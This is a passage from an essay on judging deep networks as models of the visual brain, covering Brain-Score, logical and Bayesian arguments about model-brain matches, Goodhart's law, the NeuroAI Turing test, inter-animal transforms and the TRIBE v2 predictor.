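The best argument for scoring models against neural data rests on Schrimpf and colleagues' proposal to test every model on every experiment, which would let researchers discard the less accurate models and improve the rest. The tests can include controlled experiments. If a network passed a hundred varied tests, a single confound would be unlikely to explain all its successes. A theory of a single illusion, by contrast, faces few tests that it could fail.

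In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues deny that they want to abandon deep networks. Improving such networks is the first of four approaches they recommend. They also name alternatives, such as JIM, a network that Hummel and Biederman introduced in 1992. JIM recognises simple line drawings and reproduces people's sensitivity to how an object's parts are arranged. It cannot process photographs, so Brain-Score would rate it poorly or be unable to test it. Bowers and colleagues regard the ability to process photographs as a "perk" rather than an entry requirement.

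They welcome controlled experiments on Brain-Score, provided that the benchmark measures how well a model reproduces the effect of each manipulation instead of averaging results across conditions, which hides the effect. They are building a suite of such tests, called MindSet.

Among the experiments the Brain-Score group planned to add is a 2022 study by Baker and Elder, which changed how the parts of an object fit together. The change strongly affected recognition by people but not by the four networks tested. The Brain-Score group reported that some newer models came within the noise ceiling of the human data. This is the kind of evidence the critics asked for if it holds for the effect of the change as well as for overall accuracy.

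The two sides therefore disagree less about benchmarks than the tone of the exchange suggests. The lack of a better model is a good reason to keep using deep networks, but it is not evidence that they work like the brain, since the best available model may still be a poor one. JIM is not clearly better. It explains some findings about shape that deep networks do not, but it makes no predictions about how IT neurons respond to photographs.

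The two sides also need to agree on what counts as a causal test. In 2022, Sexton and Love replaced the activity in one layer of a network with linearly transformed brain responses to the same picture. The network still recognised objects better than chance, which they took as evidence of similar representations. Bowers and colleagues point out that accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to below 10 per cent in one experiment, and from about 58 per cent to below 2 per cent in another. They add that the transformation could turn the brain's shape signals into texture signals in the network. The large drop is weak evidence against similarity, though, because noise in the brain recordings would also lower accuracy.

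### Affirming the consequent

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out the problem in formal logic. They find that researchers often write as if they were reasoning like this:

1. If a model correlates with human brain data or behaviour, it does what people do.
2. This model correlates with such data.
3. Therefore, it does what people do.

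The argument is valid, but its first premise is false. Guest and Martin cite a 2021 demonstration that neural activity in mice correlates with the price of a cryptocurrency, but this correlation does not mean that the market works like a mouse's brain.

Researchers also do not apply the premise consistently. It implies that a model that does not do what people do cannot correlate with human data. Adversarial images fool networks in ways they do not fool people, but researchers do not conclude that the networks' correlations with the brain have disappeared. They usually try to improve the network instead.

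Guest and Martin argue that the premise has to be reversed: if a model does what people do, it will correlate with human data. The reversed premise is much more plausible, but it doesn't support the conclusion that the model is right. Drawing that conclusion from a match is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. The same reasoning would infer from a wet street that it must have rained, because rain makes streets wet.

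Two clocks can look identical from the outside even though cogs drive one and a microchip drives the other. Both show the right time, but studying the mechanism of one would not reveal how the other works. Philosophers call it multiple realizability when different mechanisms can perform the same function.

Brain recordings measure internal activity, whereas the clock example compares only the times displayed. That makes recordings more informative, but two different mechanisms can match internally too. The positions of the cogs in one clock and the voltages in the other's chip all depend on the time, so a sufficiently flexible regression could predict the positions from the voltages. Jamming a cog would reveal the difference, because the clockwork would stop and the chip would keep running.

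### How far graded evidence escapes the objection

Scientists more often treat a match as evidence that makes a model more likely than as proof that the model is right. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* defends this kind of inference in general against the charge of affirming the consequent, arguing that the inference is invalid as a deduction but that learning from experience is inductive.

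Bayes' rule shows how much a match should count. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model shares the brain's mechanism. Let *a* be the probability that a model with the right mechanism would match, and *b* the probability that a model with a wrong one would. After a match, the probability that the model is right becomes

*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

Suppose that *p* is 10 per cent and *a* is 95 per cent. The result depends heavily on *b*:

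| Wrong models that would match (*b*) | Probability after a match | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 12% | 3% |

Treating a match as graded evidence therefore avoids the formal fallacy, but the evidence is strong only if models with the wrong mechanism would usually fail the test. Surveys in which very different networks score alike suggest that *b*, the probability that a model with the wrong mechanism passes, is high for linear predictivity. Such a lenient test is better at ruling models out than at confirming them. Adding benchmarks helps only if they have different weaknesses, because a network that exploits a confound in one would also pass the others that share that confound.

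Guest and Martin anticipate this reply and argue that probabilistic inference faces the same constraints, since it also needs premises that are true of the world. They add that inference to the best explanation works only when there are good explanations to choose from, and that neuroscience may not have any yet. But they accept that researchers can use correlations to "test, support, and improve" a model. Their remaining objection is mainly that researchers should justify a low value of *b* instead of assuming it.

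The contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins defended in 2024, holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to perform it. If so, a network that recognises objects as well as people do is likely to have found a solution like the brain's, and a match with neural data is stronger evidence of this than it would be for an easier task.

Höfling and colleagues doubt that this principle covers the most accurate networks. They take the weakening link between accuracy and neural fit as a sign that these networks now improve by means the brain does not use. They also suggest that moderate scores may come from general regularities in natural images, which almost any visual system would learn. The principle could still hold for tasks that demand more than naming the object in a photograph.

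### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law states that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Schools judged by exam results, for example, may teach pupils to pass exams and neglect the subject. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* applies the law to brain scores. It argues that neuroscientists have never agreed on what makes a model good, adopted neural predictivity as a stand-in, and then overfitted to it. A companion version, *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, calls for a more varied set of methods.

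A score can become a target in several ways, and the remedies differ.

Researchers may try many networks and keep the one with the highest score, as Kubilius and colleagues did when they developed CORnet-S. Suppose each network's score is the sum of its real likeness to the brain and an unrelated quirk that the measure rewards. If both are normally distributed across networks with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 100 networks should lead the average by about 3.5 points, but only half of that lead will come from real likeness. The chosen network is still more brain-like than average, but less so than its score suggests.

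Testing the winning network on new recordings removes any part of its lead that came from chance. The lead may still come from a quirk that always raises the network's score on that measure, such as its strongest directions happening to suit the regression, and researchers need a different measure to detect this.

A researcher can use a model's score against neural data to choose a setting, as Margalit and colleagues did with the TDANN's spatial weight. This is less likely to cause overfitting than searching through hundreds of designs, but only results that played no part in the choice count as independent predictions.

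**Training on recordings.** Training a network on neural recordings optimizes its score most strongly, because training can adjust millions of weights to raise it. The artificial data of Cloos and colleagues show how far optimization can raise a score, although a network that must also perform a task has less freedom. Besides the usual tests on new stimuli and new subjects, the match needs checking with a measure that was not in the training objective.

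Goodhart's law explains less about the large surveys than *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores* implies. Engineers built most of the surveyed networks to label photographs, predict video or match pictures with captions, and did not choose them for their brain scores. When such networks tie, it is more likely because the measure never distinguished good models very well.

### Matching a brain as well as brains match each other

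Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should have to match a brain as closely as brains match each other. To pass Alan Turing's original test, a machine had to converse in a way that could pass for a person's conversation. Their version also requires that a model's internal activity could pass for that of another brain.

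1. Choose a way of measuring the distance between two sets of responses, such as one based on regression or RSA.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of animals or people.
3. Measure the distance between the model and each of them.
4. Use a statistical test to compare the two sets of distances.

Both sets of distances should first be corrected for noise in the recordings. The model passes if the test then finds no significant difference between them and the distances to the model are not larger on average. A model of a whole brain must also match behaviour, while a model of one area can be given only the internal part of the test.

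By this standard, models have little room left to improve on some popular benchmarks. Feather and colleagues report that the best models reach about 90 per cent of the agreement between individuals for macaque IT, for human fMRI with natural images, and for mouse visual cortex. The best models are still far below the agreement between animals in macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex, and clearly below the agreement between individuals for RSA in human auditory cortex. Feather and colleagues conclude that researchers need new benchmarks more than small improvements on the old ones.

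The test has a statistical weakness, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The IT recordings of Majaj and colleagues came from two monkeys, which gives two distances between brains (one in each direction) and two between the model and a brain. Even if both model distances are larger than both distances between brains, a rank test cannot give a *p*-value below 1/3. At the usual threshold of 0.05, no model could fail this part of the test, so the result would depend entirely on the comparison of averages. A better rule would set in advance the largest difference that counts as equivalent and require enough animals to detect a larger one.

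The result also depends on the measure. Feather and colleagues leave that choice to the user, but recommend the strictest measure that suits the scientific question. A model can pass a permissive one for the same reasons it gets a high brain score. But the framework can also accommodate the controlled experiments that Bowers and colleagues want, by comparing the effect of a manipulation.

Scores relative to a ceiling can hide how little of the response a model explains. Bowers and colleagues note that in three of the datasets in the 2021 language study by Schrimpf and colleagues, the explainable variance was only 4 to 10 per cent of the total. Höfling and colleagues also caution that equal scores mean less when they are low, because there are many more ways to match a brain poorly than to match it well.

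### Learning the mapping from pairs of animals

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose choosing between a strict and a flexible mapping by experiment. They define the Inter-Animal Transform Class as the strictest set of mappings that can predict one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. A model then has to match each animal through mappings from this class.

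They could not search every possible mapping, so they compared a handful of candidates. A good candidate should predict the same area accurately across animals while keeping different areas apart. To measure this, they used the silhouette score:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* is the average distance from one area to the same area in other animals, and *b* is its average distance to different areas. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A mapping that is too strict makes *a* large because it fails to match the same area across animals, while one that is too flexible makes *b* small because it makes different areas look alike.

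Thobani and colleagues first tried this on copies of one artificial network trained from different random starting weights. Linear regression predicted one copy's responses from another's only moderately well. The cause was softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), the function that each unit in this network applies to its total input. It turns negative totals into small positive numbers. Before this step, a linear mapping related the copies' values almost perfectly.

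Suppose one unit's total input is *u* and a unit in another copy receives −*u*. When *u* is 3, 0 and −3, the softplus function gives the first unit outputs of 3.05, 0.69 and 0.05, and the second 0.05, 0.69 and 3.05. No straight line fits those three pairs, although the inputs are opposites. The researchers therefore designed a mapping that reverses softplus, applies a linear transformation and then applies softplus again. It predicted the other copies much better than ordinary regression and separated the layers better.

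In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of this mapping again did best, ahead of ordinary regression. Soft matching, a form of one-to-one mapping for populations of different sizes, did worst at predicting responses in other mice. In human fMRI from the Natural Scenes Dataset, ridge regression did best, both at predicting responses in the same area in other people and at distinguishing between areas. The extra step made no noticeable difference there, perhaps because each voxel averages the activity of so many neurons.

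This partly restores the case for linear regression, but Thobani and colleagues run the regression in both directions, because any two brains should be able to predict each other. Suppose a brain area contains only a signal *f*, while a model contains *f* and an unrelated signal *g*. The model predicts the brain area perfectly, but the brain area predicts only half of the model.

The effect of topography on the scores depended on the direction of prediction. When the models predicted human responses in the ventral stream, the TDANN scored about the same as networks without the spatial loss, as Margalit and colleagues had found for macaque IT. When brain responses predicted the models' responses, the scores differed strongly, and the TDANNs with a spatial weight of 0.25 or 0.5 scored as the most brain-like. This suggests that the spatial constraint removed features with no counterpart in the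 brain.

Another possible explanation is that a TDANN's responses may be easier to predict from any source, brain or not, because they have fewer independent directions than those of its unconstrained control. Dimensionality is probably not the whole explanation, since the comparison included networks trained with the older absolute loss, which have even fewer independent directions. One could check this directly by predicting each model from an unrelated network and seeing whether the TDANN still has an advantage. The result is also not fully independent of the model's design, because Margalit and colleagues used the same human dataset when they chose the weight of 0.25.

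Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a model from a brain is also limited by the recordings, which sample only some of an area's neurons. If the unrecorded neurons carry *g*, the model will wrongly appear to contain a spurious feature. The simulated population is also a simplification, since its members differ only in their random starting weights and real animals differ in more ways.

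### A region's relations to other regions

The tests so far compare a model with one brain area at a time. In their alignment pattern analysis, Höfling and colleagues also test whether the model relates to the other areas the way that area does. They reason that a good model of V1 should predict V1 well and higher areas less well, because V1 itself does.

To obtain the pattern for V1, they use one person's V1 activity to predict another person's activity in each of 19 visual areas. This gives a list of 19 scores. They make a second list using a layer of the model in place of V1 and correlate the two. An invented example with four areas shows how this separates models with equal scores:

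| Source of the prediction | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face area | Correlation with V1's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | – |
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Both models score 0.7 in V1, but only model A gets worse towards the face area as V1 does.

In the fMRI data, the patterns were consistent across people and distinct for each area. None of the 47 models reproduced them as well as another brain did. The V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the best overall scores, matched the patterns of most areas poorly. When Höfling and colleagues kept only the models equivalent to the best one in both score and pattern, far fewer candidates remained for most areas.

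The researchers compared the patterns with the density of nerve fibres in scans of 1,065 people to check that the patterns reflect real relations between areas. The similarity was above chance in six areas: V1, V2, V3, V3B, V7 and IPS1. This gives some independent support for the patterns in early visual cortex but much less for those in the higher areas of the ventral stream.

The correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so a model that predicts every area badly could still have the right pattern. A model therefore has to pass both requirements. Confounds are a harder problem, because each pattern consists of ordinary RSA or regression scores. If a confound in the videos affects different areas to different degrees, a model that captures only the confound could reproduce part of the pattern.

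None of these stricter tests intervenes on the brain or the model. They can lower the share of wrong models that match, which makes a match more informative, but two systems with different mechanisms could still pass all of them.

### Predicting responses and explaining them

A model can be useful without sharing the brain's mechanism. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, which predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and text. It learns to predict activity across the brain from the features of existing AI models, including V-JEPA 2. An earlier version beat 262 other teams in the 2025 Algonauts competition to predict brain responses to films.

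d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on about 450 hours of fMRI from 25 people and tested it on datasets with 695 others. In the dataset with the clearest recordings, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the average response of people it had never seen. That is about twice as high as the correlation between a typical individual's scan and the group average. After further training on up to an hour of a new person's data, it predicted that person two to four times as well as a linear model trained from scratch. In a separate test, accuracy kept rising with more training data and showed no sign of a plateau.

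They also ran simulated experiments in which they gave the model pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters. It predicted the strongest responses in the regions already known to respond to each category. It also predicted that sentences, compared with lists of words, would activate the left hemisphere more than the right. This partly meets the demand for controlled tests, because the short, isolated pictures were very different from the films and stories used in training.

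Localizers produce some of the largest and best-known effects in fMRI. Films are full of faces and places, so TRIBE v2 could have learned from them where the brain responds to each category. A better test would separate properties that usually occur together, such as a face's shape and texture, and have the model predict the result before anyone ran the scan.

Even perfect predictions of this kind would leave much unexplained. TRIBE v2 places its face responses correctly because it learned their location from brain recordings, so it cannot show why the brain has a face region. The TDANN formed face patches without being trained on any recordings, so its patches are evidence about what could produce them. TRIBE v2 is still a much better tool for planning a scan.

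The difference is also clear when researchers intervene on the models. In Topo-Omni, suppressing the face-selective units changes the model's output, because later stages receive their activity. In TRIBE v2, the predicted brain activity is the final output. Setting the predicted response of the face region to zero would change only that part of the map, so the model cannot predict how damage to that region would affect a person's perception. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer and does not model how it produces behaviour.
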